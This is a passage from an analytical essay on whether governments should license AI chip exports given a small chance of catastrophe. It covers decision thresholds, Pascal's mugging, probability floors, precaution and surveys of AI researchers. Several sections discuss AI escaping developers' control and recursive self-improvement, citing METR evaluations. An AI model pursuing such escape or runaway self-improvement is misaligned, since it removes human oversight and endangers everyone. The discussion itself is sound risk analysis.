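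Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, uses an example about vaccines. In a simplified version, a virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Beforehand, parents might well choose the second for their own child. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each would have a much stronger objection to the second vaccine than any child would have to the first.

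Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, and Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) argues that contractualists should do so because the ex ante view has implications they would find very hard to accept. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that judging only by outcomes would forbid many ordinary activities, since somebody in a whole population is almost bound to die from them. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under.

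Human extinction is an unusual case in this debate. With the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die, whereas the chips carry a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. A contractualist who judges outcomes must then decide whether to discount objections from an outcome that will probably never happen. Counting them in full would rule out any export with the slightest chance of disaster. Discounting them by 99.9% gives each person the same objection as on the ex ante view, so the two views seem to give much the same answer here.

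Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) suggests instead discounting objections for real chance, usually illustrated by a roll of dice, but not for ignorance. If facts about the technology already settle whether the model would be catastrophic, the 0.1% may mostly reflect ignorance. The objection then keeps nearly its full strength if the danger is real and vanishes if it isn't. This gives little guidance to an official who doesn't know which is true.

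Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has a more practical test. He starts from a right not to be put at risk, which others may override if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all get to drive. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) recommends identifying who is at risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A chip export could easily produce one, because the exporting government and the AI company decide and benefit, while most of the people at risk do neither. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter 2019) lists other factors in Hansson's approach, including whether people accept a risk and how far they can influence it.

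Defenders of adding everything up can appeal to the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society before knowing who they would be. If each had an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose the rules with the best expected result. Everyone would then have reason to accept an expected-cost rule. But real people know whether they own shares in the AI company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps in judging actual risks.

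Hansson's test is the more persuasive guide for exports because it depends on whether the people in danger get anything in return. The formula can incorporate this test if R includes only benefits that reach the people at risk, which makes R smaller and lowers the threshold. So for a 0.1% danger, the fairness objection mostly strengthens the case for refusal. It would weaken that case only if the danger were tiny and everyone shared in the benefits.

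### When refusing is dangerous too

So far, we have treated the loss of some benefits as the worst result of a refusal. But if the AI company is more careful than its rivals, refusing it chips might let a less careful company or state take the lead and cause a catastrophe.

Let q be the probability that refusing leads to a catastrophe that supplying would have avoided, and let T be the cost of that catastrophe. The expected cost of supplying is still pS, but the expected cost of refusing is now (1 − p)R + qT. Refusing is better when pS > (1 − p)R + qT, so the threshold becomes

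p* = (R + qT)/(R + S).

In the chip example, the model would save an expected 10,000 lives, so R is 10,000. Suppose either catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

| Chance that refusing leads to catastrophe (q) | Threshold for refusing (p*) | Decision on an order with a 0.1% danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125%, or 1 in 800,000 | Refuse |
| 0.01% | 0.0101% | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 0.1001% | License, narrowly |
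| 1% | About 1% | License |

When either choice could lead to catastrophe, the ordinary benefits hardly matter, so the official is essentially comparing two chances of disaster and the threshold is almost equal to q. Making both disasters worse by the same proportion no longer lowers the threshold much, so the third premise fails.

The threshold can even exceed 100%. In the earlier example of missiles for a people facing genocide, refusal would add 20,000 expected murders, while the missiles might cause 500 deaths if misused. Dividing 20,000 by 500 gives a threshold of 4,000%, so on this reasoning even certain misuse would not justify refusal. Someone who thinks it worse to contribute to a crime than to fail to prevent one would give the murders less weight, but at the example's 60% chance of misuse, they would have to cut that weight by more than 98% to reverse the result.

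This formula would be easy to abuse. Almost any seller can name a less scrupulous rival, and q is at least as hard to estimate as p. Officials should require the same quality of evidence for both. If they dismiss a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from the export as speculation, they can't rely on an equally speculative 0.1% chance from a rival.

The value of q also depends on what other governments do. Suppose that two states each supply chips to a different AI company, and that each state's supply adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If only one state refuses, the other state's company takes the lead and cuts corners, which adds 0.15%. Each state should therefore supply as long as the other does, because refusing would add more risk than supplying. Together they create a risk of about 0.2%. If both refused, neither company would have a rival and the risk would be zero. An agreement between the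 states could therefore lower q, and with it the threshold, even if no one learned anything new about the technology.

### Which benefits count

Including profit in R makes a large difference for ordinary weapons. Suppose the bombs from the earlier example would earn their maker $3 billion, and an official values a life at $10 million. The profit is then worth 300 lives, which equals the 300 deaths the bombs might cause, so the threshold is 50%. The official would therefore approve the sale despite a 40% chance of unlawful strikes. The EU's rule that commercial interests may not affect the criteria prevents this calculation.

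Including the same profit hardly changes the threshold for the chip order. It raises R from 10,000 to 10,300, which moves the threshold from one in 800,000 to about one in 777,000. A government that included the profit would reach the same decision, but there is still a good moral reason to leave it out, because it goes mainly to the company's owners while everyone shares the danger.

Security is harder to exclude, since the Arms Trade Treaty expressly requires states to consider it. A model that protects hospitals from cyberattacks benefits people who are also at risk from the model. A military advantage is a more doubtful benefit, because it can make a neighbouring country less secure. An official who counts the advantage should subtract that loss of security from it.

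Cures are the benefit that most deserves to be counted, provided they reach people outside the countries that buy and sell the chips. They could also save enough lives to change the decision. If the model were certain to lead to treatments that saved 100 million lives, the threshold would rise to about 1.2%, and a 0.1% risk would no longer justify refusal.

That calculation assumes that a refusal loses the treatments for good, but a state can reverse a refusal the next year, while an extinction is permanent. If the 100 million lives were spread evenly over 50 years and the refusal delayed the treatments by one year, R would be two million lives and the threshold about 0.025%, so the official should refuse again. The delay is justified only if someone uses the year to learn more about the danger or reduce it. Otherwise officials will face the same choice a year later, and enough one-year refusals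 in a row would lose all 100 million lives.

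## Very small probabilities: whether some may be ignored

A threshold that falls as the possible harm gets worse may have no lowest point. For example, an official is about to license a shipment of ordinary office servers, whose benefits are worth about 10 lives. An anonymous letter claims that a secret group at the buyer's company will use the servers to kill everyone on Earth. The official thinks the writer is a crank and puts the chance that the letter is true at one in 100 million. But if R is 10 lives and S is eight billion, the threshold R/(R + S) is about one in 800 million. The official's estimate is above that, so the official should refuse the licence.

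The official might decide on reflection that the probability is closer to one in 10 billion, which would allow the sale. The writer could then point out that extinction would also prevent the births of 100 trillion people, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) cites as one of the more conservative estimates of how many people are still to come. That lowers the threshold to one in 10 trillion, so the official should refuse again, and anyone could stop any sale this way by writing letters.

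### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. The mugger promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in his wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

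Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised the original version, which is closer to the export case. In it, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the magic with claims about human extinction. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of a particular ale, saying that a deadly disease is on the way and that the ale's brewery, which also develops vaccines, is £2 short on its electricity bill.

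The technical term for a theory on which Pascal should pay is "fanatical". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, is better than a certain but modest benefit. For harms, this means that an official should give up the certain benefits of a sale to avoid any chance, however tiny, of a large enough harm.

The official has a couple of ways to answer the letter without ignoring small probabilities altogether. One is to consider that another crank could write to say that *refusing* the servers will doom everyone. If the official has no more reason to believe one letter than the other, the two dangers cancel out. But the two probabilities have to be almost exactly equal. With 100 trillion lives at stake, a difference of one in a trillion in the first writer's favor adds 100 expected deaths, ten times the value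 of the sale.

The official could also count only people who are alive today. That caps S at eight billion, so the threshold for the servers can't fall below one in 800 million. But the original letter, with its probability of one in 100 million, still succeeds.

### The case for a floor

If probabilities below some threshold could be ignored, the official could throw the letter away. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the 1710s that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Kosonen collects some of the thresholds proposed since. Buffon, an 18th-century French naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's.

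The present-day philosopher Bradley Monton ignores probabilities below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher. Monton accepts that the choice is subjective "within reason", but a licensing office would need to defend its choice to companies whose licences it refuses and to the public it exposes to risk.

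In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that in some situations, people who always follow expected value will almost certainly end up needlessly poor and close to death. His main argument is against a common defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions. He replies that each of us lives only once and doesn't make enough decisions for one-in-a-quadrillion gambles to average out. He concludes that we should ignore such gambles if we care how our lives actually go.

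Wilkinson accepts that Monton's argument has some force for a person's private choices, but not for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so if enough of them take actions with a small chance of success, some will succeed. This reply works for ordinary arms exports, because the UK alone makes thousands of licensing decisions a year. It works less well for extinction, because no later decisions would remain to average out the loss. But that is an odd reason to ignore extinction, and Monton's argument gives no particular probability below which to ignore it.

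Nicholas J. J. Smith, another philosopher, argues that a person may ignore outcomes whose probability is merely close to zero. Every theory ignores outcomes with a probability of zero, and because people can't calculate probabilities exactly, any workable rule must tolerate a small error. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need to tolerate errors too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and so on up to certainty. Smith can deny that the tolerance can be applied repeatedly, but he would need a reason. In the version he prefers, the margin is also set small enough in each case that a choice with finitely many outcomes never requires ignoring any of them, so the rule doesn't block the mugger's argument.

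Many people reject fanaticism simply because it sounds absurd. Wilkinson answers that people judge small probabilities poorly, so their intuitions about a chance of one in a quadrillion are unreliable. He cites studies in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and in which mock jurors were as ready to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

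The remaining argument is practical. Officials have limited time and can't investigate every story someone might invent. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that the risk researchers Aven and Seif defend the floor as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". On this view, the floor is a rule for deciding which possibilities to investigate, and it needs no deeper justification. It would still be a bad rule if it regularly excluded dangers that mattered.

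### What a floor gets wrong

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, describe a playground committee choosing between two paints that differ only in that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the probability threshold for ignoring risks, the paints count as equally good, though the committee should obviously pick the safe one. They add that people following the same rule would disregard free safety measures. For example, a chipmaker could decline to switch on a free security feature because the danger it prevents is too unlikely to count.

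Monton lets tiny probabilities break ties, but this does not help if the security feature costs even one cent per shipment. The options are then not tied, and under the floor the cent should not be spent. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) makes the general point that tie-breaking fails when one option is almost, but not quite, better in every respect.

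A floor also makes tiny differences in probability decisive. If the floor is one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance that one person dies counts, but a 0.99-in-a-million chance that everyone dies does not. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a related defect: below the floor, people become indifferent between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a much worse one. Making the boundary vague blurs the cutoff but does not remove the sudden change in how much a danger matters. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either this sort of sensitivity to small differences in probability or something he finds just as strange, that multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse which option is better. A regulator might reasonably accept a sharp cutoff, because speed limits and tax thresholds have them too.

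Beckstead and Thomas give a more general argument, in which someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for a ticket for 100 years that works with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

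Three premises can't all be true: each trade is an improvement; if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C; and the last ticket is worse than the first. Fanatics reject the third. Defenders of a floor say that at some point a trade stops being an improvement, so that no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this view "timidity" and find it, like the alternatives, hard to believe. They note that the same problem arises for harms.

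For an official who counts only living people, the paradox is much weaker. Lowering the probability of harm from certainty to one in a million, by 0.1% at a time, takes about 13,800 steps. If the harm starts at one death and can't exceed eight billion, it can grow by an average of only 0.17% per step, whereas the devil multiplies his prize by ten each time. A slightly larger but slightly less likely harm is not obviously worse, so a person could reject some of the steps without seeming unreasonable. The devil's argument is therefore mainly a problem for people who count vast numbers of future lives.

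Another difficulty is deciding which outcomes the floor applies to. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years. If we treat a catastrophe in each particular hour as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about one in 88 million, and a one-in-a-million floor would discard them all. Kosonen, who makes this point about asteroids, sees no reason to prefer one way of dividing up outcomes over another. To avoid this problem, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and disregarding only the extremes at either end, except to break ties, though they don't endorse the resulting view. With the same floor, this would remove roughly the worst one-in-a-million slice of probability and leave nearly all of the 0.1%.

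Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue the idea with an account on which officials could ignore a possibility because it is abnormal rather than because it is improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if Smith is right, his proposal would not settle much about frontier AI, since experts who disagree about whether training could cause a catastrophe will also disagree about whether one would be abnormal.

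Finally, *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that people who round small probabilities down to zero can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss. Licensing offices rarely face such trades, but companies could divide up their orders so that the risk from each one is small enough to be ignored.

### One hundred small licences

Suppose a government sets the floor at one in a thousand and considers 100 licences, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand risk of catastrophe. Each licence is well below the floor, so the government ignores the risk every time. Across all 100 licences, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, ten times the floor.

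Buffon's own example has this flaw. A man with a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying today may sensibly ignore it, but if he faces the same chance every day, he has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, a risk that people buy life insurance to cover.

If the dangers shared a cause, as in the earlier comparison of nuclear and AI orders, the total would be smaller and could be as low as one in ten thousand. An official who looks at the licences one at a time can't know that the total is negligible.

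Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a probability floor creates a dilemma. If people apply the floor to each local decision, they may collectively ignore a danger that is almost certain to kill someone. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they need to predict every future decision that might add to the danger, which no regulator can do.

An official could add up the risks of all the licences that supply the same training project, so that a company could not get below the floor by splitting a large order into 100 small ones. But ten separate projects at 0.09% each would all stay below the floor, even though their combined risk would be about 0.9%.

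If the risk is added up over each supplier's yearly sales, a chipmaker that sells all 100 shipments in one year would have to count the full 1%. If 20 chipmakers sold five shipments each, each would have a total of 0.05% and could ignore it. A single firm could also ignore the risk by spreading its sales over 20 years.

Governments could agree on a maximum total risk for all suppliers combined, say 0.1% a year, and deduct each licence's risk from that budget. If each licence carried a risk of one in ten thousand, the budget would cover about ten licences. This solves the splitting problem for that year, but over a century it still allows a total risk of about 9.5%. To keep the total over a century to 0.1%, the yearly budget would have to be about 0.001%.

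Unlike a probability floor, a shared risk budget counts small risks instead of ignoring them. States would have to agree on how to estimate each licence's risk and how to divide the allowance, and every exporter would have a reason to understate its share of the risk. Without such an agreement, a state can still set a budget for its own licences.

Kosonen uses a different example to defend looking at the group. An EA Forum *Summary* of her later paper describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If people ignore small probabilities, nobody launches any of them, even though launching them all would almost certainly save the planet. A reader of the summary objected that people control only their own choices, so the probability that a whole group makes a difference shouldn't matter to any one of them. That is a fair objection to asking a single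 chipmaker to count its competitors' sales, but a government should still add up its own licences because it chooses the policy that covers all of them.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. It would normally tolerate at most one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. For large accidents, it also limits the probability of the event itself. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, published targets for reactor accidents in 1999.

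| Body | What the figure measures | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | One person's risk of death per year, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million |
| Health and Safety Executive | One member of the public's risk of death per year, highest tolerable | 1 in 10,000 |
| Health and Safety Executive | An accident that kills 50 or more people, per year | 1 in 5,000 |
| Nuclear advisory group | Severe core damage per existing reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 |
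| Nuclear advisory group | Severe core damage per new reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 |

None of these is a floor in the philosophers' sense. Even for risks below one in a million, the British regulator expects employers to take any further precautions that are reasonably practicable, so the free safety feature would still be compulsory. The nuclear figures apply to each reactor. With about 440 power reactors in the world, a 1-in-10,000 risk at each would mean about a 4% chance each year that at least one core suffers severe damage.

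The limits also don't transfer easily to extinction. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would count as broadly acceptable under the limit for individuals, because that limit ignores how many people share a risk. The regulator did not propose extending its limit for accidents killing 50 people to extinction. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that would kill eight billion people would have to be rarer than one in 800 billion per year, and no one could show that any advanced technology met that standard.

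A famous limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the world comes from the American atomic bomb project. During the Second World War, physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations had come out slightly lower.

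"Three in a million" is weak evidence of what anyone calculated in 1945, or of what risk they were prepared to take. Buck's article appeared 14 years after the first test. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton described a stricter condition, that nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. The 1946 technical report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, later insisted that ignition was impossible.

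AI has no agreed figure for acceptable risk yet. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies each promised to define their own level at which severe risks would be "intolerable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies state how much risk is too much. Because such risks are hard to estimate, it advised relying mainly on limits to what a model can do, and using the risk figure to help set those limits. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also has companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

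### Where AI estimates fall

Kosonen lists several estimates of the danger from AI over roughly the next 100 years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction, at 1 in 10. In a 2018 survey of experts, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) very conservatively put the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse at 1 in 1,000 or more. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they predate today's systems.

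These probabilities are far above any plausible threshold for ignoring a risk. Even 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's figure and two trillion times Monton's. Spread evenly over a century, it is about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the risk that the British regulator considers broadly acceptable for an individual, though the regulator might tolerate it if precautions were in place. Ord's figure comes to roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the most that the regulator would normally let anyone impose on the public. The risk would be as low as one in a million per year only if Ord's figure were about 1,000 times too high.

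The crank's letter about the office servers is different because nothing supports it except the writer's word, so an official may throw it away. A probability floor is a reasonable way to spare officials from answering such letters, but suppliers could misuse it. If the 1-in-1,000 danger were divided equally among 10,000 chip orders, each order would carry a risk of 1 in 10 million. With a floor of 1 in a million per order, every supplier could ignore its share, and nobody would be responsible for the total.

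## Speculative harm: deciding when the probability is unknown

Two bags each hold 10,000 balls. The first has exactly one black ball, so drawing it is improbable, but the probability is known to be one in 10,000. The second has between one and 2,000 black balls, and nobody knows how many. The chance of drawing a black ball from it could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in five, and anyone who names a single figure is guessing.

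Published estimates of the danger from AI are at least that far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of below 0.01% from Yann LeCun and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's systems. Some people on the list mean human extinction and others include a permanent loss of control, which explains some of the spread but can hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

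Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Decision-makers face risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and ignorance when they can't list the outcomes. Deep uncertainty, in which the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities or none, usually comes with some ignorance. The European Environment Agency considers it virtually certain that some factors will remain outside any risk assessment. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about what would probably happen if AI systems began designing their own successors.

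Suppose an official must refuse a chip order if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, roughly the threshold in the earlier example where refusing the order carried a 1% danger of its own. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the whole range from 0.01% to 20% applies to the project the chips would serve. The official should license the order at the bottom of the range and refuse it at the top.

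Averaging the two ends of the range doesn't settle the decision, because the outcome depends on which kind of average the official chooses. The ordinary average is about 10%, which means refusal. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.45%, which means approval.

A wide range of probability estimates does not affect the decision if the threshold for refusal lies outside it. With a threshold of one in 800,000, the official should refuse even at the low end of the range, and with a threshold of 50%, the official should approve even at the high end. If the threshold falls inside the range, the official cannot decide from the estimates alone.

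The official has to decide even when the probability is unknown, and any decision implies a view about that probability. But the implied figure would come from the official's temperament, not from the evidence. A company that lost a large order could fairly ask why another official would have approved it.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Environmental lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades through the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. One motive was the history of substances such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused disease, and by the time scientists did, many people were already ill.

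The principle has many versions, and the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them: a harm, a state of knowledge and a remedy. If an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, a certain remedy follows. The EU's arms-export test also fits this pattern. The table compares it with the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, and with a stronger statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote at Wingspread in the United States in 1998.

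| Rule | Harm | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU clear-risk test | Serious violations | A "clear risk" that the goods "might be used" for them | Refuse |
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures for that reason |
| Wingspread statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |

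The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement say that precaution doesn't require full scientific certainty, but they set no minimum level of evidence. Read literally, their wording about certainty would cover the anonymous letter about the office servers, since nobody has full scientific certainty that it is false.

The philosopher David Resnik filled that gap with a test of plausibility. In his version, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which might appeal to precedent, analogy, coherence with other knowledge or explanatory power. Resnik stresses that plausible doesn't mean probable, so someone can accept a threat as plausible and still think it almost certain not to happen.

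"Reasonable measures" is also vaguer than "refuse". Resnik wants these measures to be effective, proportional to the threat, cost-effective and consistent with responses to similar threats. The European Environment Agency likewise recommends different strengths of evidence for different purposes. A plausible threat could easily justify asking an AI company for test results, but a refusal would need stronger evidence.

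### Preparing for the worst case

The strictest rule for acting without probabilities is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a poor rule for general use. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the 5 is very unlikely.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, therefore reserves maximin for special cases. He adapted four conditions from John Rawls, the American political philosopher:

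- people cannot know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates of them
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count

The chip order seems to meet the condition about probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable if any outcome is. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone dying of a disease that the new model might help cure cares a great deal about that gain. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction might well be one of them, but then even a certain cure for cancer would not outweigh a credible threat of extinction. A government can avoid this extreme position by refusing the order for one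 year at a time, because it then gives up only the benefits lost to a year's delay.

Maximin is also useful only if the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. If a rival with weaker safeguards might cause the same catastrophe after a refusal, refusing and approving have equally bad worst outcomes, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, but he defends a version of it for catastrophes. He thinks regulators should take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic and they cannot reliably estimate its probability. Unlike a strict follower of maximin, he also wants them to count the cost of the precautions and any dangers the precautions create. For irreversible harms, he adds that it can be worth paying to keep open the option of acting later. That reasoning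 suits temporary refusals to export chips fairly well.

Sunstein's version supports spending something on an unquantified danger without specifying how much. It is easier to defend than Gardiner's, but it gives an official less guidance on whether to block a particular sale.

### When precaution forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection to stronger versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid everything. If a government must avoid any act that might lead to disaster, it cannot supply the chips, because the model might escape its developers' control, but it also cannot refuse to supply them, because a less careful rival might take the lead.

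People who agree to be cautious can still disagree about which option is cautious. In one of Hansson's examples, a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it or make no difference, but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson puts the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of treating the lake is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, while the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone.

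Another rule, minimax regret, favours treating the lake. Regret is the difference between what people got and the best they could have got. Doing nothing leaves people 7 points worse off if the treatment would have worked, while using the treatment leaves them 5 points worse off if it was pointless. Hansson thinks maximin is the proper reading of precaution because it concentrates on the worst case. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

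The philosopher Daniel Steel has a more useful answer to Sunstein's complaint. He requires a remedy to pass the same test used to justify it. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to reject a sale, then the bare possibility that refusing would cause a catastrophe is enough to reject the refusal. That version of the rule is therefore useless, and officials need to demand better evidence. If more than one remedy then passes, Steel prefers the least costly.

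If officials count only dangers with a described mechanism, some of whose steps people have observed, the danger from a rival looks weaker than the danger it is supposed to offset. Both require a model capable of causing a catastrophe, but the danger from a rival also requires that the refusal put the rival ahead and that the rival be less careful. A company that warns officials about a reckless competitor has also conceded that frontier training can be catastrophic. It can still argue that its own safeguards are better, but officials can examine those.

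This doesn't always break the tie. If there is good evidence that a particular rival is close behind and careless, Steel's test would rule out both an unconditional licence and an outright refusal. The official would then have to look for a third option, such as a licence that requires outside testing before each delivery.

### Credible scenarios and invented ones

All of these rules depend on separating credible threats from imaginary ones. A described mechanism, observations of some of its steps, and agreement among experts can each help. The anonymous letter about the servers had none of these.

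A proposed mechanism for harm is valuable largely because critics can check it. Some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The threat was worth investigating, and because they could describe how it would happen, they could calculate that it wouldn't.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A scenario with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 3%, yet people often find a longer story more convincing than a short one. Each extra step makes the scenario less credible, although seeing steps actually happen makes it more so.

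*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines possible routes from AI to catastrophe the way engineers study how a machine might fail. One element is recursive self-improvement, in which each round of AI research makes the systems better at the next. The paper distinguishes AI systems that help with research, which clearly exist, from a sustained process that needs little human direction, which remains uncertain.

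Researchers have been testing that element directly. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do, but METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

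By November the evidence looked more worrying. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' ability to do AI R&D was also getting harder to measure.

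Test results now support one step in the scenario, whereas none supported the physicists' fear about the atmosphere. These results do not show runaway improvement, let alone a catastrophe.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from a late-2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

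Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, double the median for the broader question. Extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, so the difference came from the wording or from who happened to answer each question.

Survey results also depend on who agrees to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined an invitation to take the survey. He thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people worried about extinction. If others who share his opinion also declined, the results overstate the field's concern. Selection probably also helps explain why the median answer from the audience at a public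 Harvard event on the subject was much higher, at around 50%.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worries them most about AI. The team concluded that existential danger was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a person can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about harms that are already happening. But it suggests that many of the people who gave percentages had not thought much about them before being asked.

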